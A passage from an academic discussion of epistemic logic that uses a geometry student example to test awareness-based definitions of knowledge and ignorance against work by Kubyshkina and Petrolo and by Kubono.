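Even in the geometry example, the model leaves out the student's reasoning. If the examiner asks student b whether the two angles add up to 60 degrees, she becomes aware of that sentence. All three worlds now look different to her, and she explicitly knows that the angles add up to 60 and that x is 30, even though she hasn't thought of the exterior angle theorem. The modeller could add the theorem as another sentence, with worlds where it fails, but would have to do the same for every step at which a student might get stuck. Konolige's and Pucella's rules handle this better, because under them a student who cannot derive the sum of the angles does not know it, even if somebody mentions it.

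### Ignorance and vocabulary

Philosophers have met the same problem in defining ignorance. In *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026) count an agent as ignorant whether φ is true if she leaves open both worlds where φ is true and worlds where it is false, or if she does not grasp what φ is about. In an example they adapt from Robert Stalnaker, William III of England knew that England could avoid a war with France but had no concept of nuclear war. He was therefore ignorant whether "England can avoid a war with France, and it either can or cannot avoid a nuclear war with France" is true, although this is logically equivalent to what he knew.

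They also restate logical omniscience as the claim that an agent who is not ignorant of φ is not ignorant of anything φ implies. For ignorance whether, this fails even if everybody grasps everything. An agent can tell that a contradiction is false, so she is not ignorant whether it is true, but it implies every sentence, including many she is ignorant of. An agent who grasps the subject of a logical truth is never ignorant of that truth. William was ignorant of one because he did not grasp its subject.

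Kubyshkina and Petrolo have no separate operators for implicit and explicit knowledge. But they count an agent as free of ignorance when her information settles the question and she grasps it, which amounts to the awareness definition. The geometry example therefore counts against their definition too. Student b's information settles what x is and she understands the question, so the definition wrongly implies that she isn't ignorant of the answer.

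It may be possible to keep the awareness definition and change the meaning of implicit knowledge instead. *On Translating Epistemic Operators in a Logic of Awareness* (Kubono 2026) compares Kubono and Tojo's logic with the variant of the economists' models that starts from implicit knowledge, and shows that "implicit knowledge" means different things in the two. K in the logic does not depend on what the agent is aware of, whereas implicit knowledge at a state in the economists' models depends on that state's vocabulary. Translated into the logic, the economists' implicit knowledge of φ requires φ to be true in every world the agent reaches by going to a world that looks like her own, then to one her information does not separate from that world, and then to one that looks like the second.

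The proof assumes that the agent is aware of the same things in every world, and it covers only sentences that mention exactly those things. For student b, one such sentence is "DA equals DC, angles opposite equal sides are equal, and x is 30 degrees". She implicitly knows it in the sense of K. But the three steps can lead from w to v, from v to u, and then stay at u, where the sentence is false. So at the state described in her own vocabulary, she does not implicitly know it in the economists' sense.

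The construction needs a small repair to give this result. It merges w and v into a single state because they look alike to b, but then defines that state's alternatives from only one of the two worlds. Since w and v give different alternatives, the merged state needs those of both.

Implicit knowledge in the economists' models already depends on b's vocabulary, so the awareness definition could give the right result for her there without further change. Kubono leaves the comparison between the two notions of explicit knowledge for future work.
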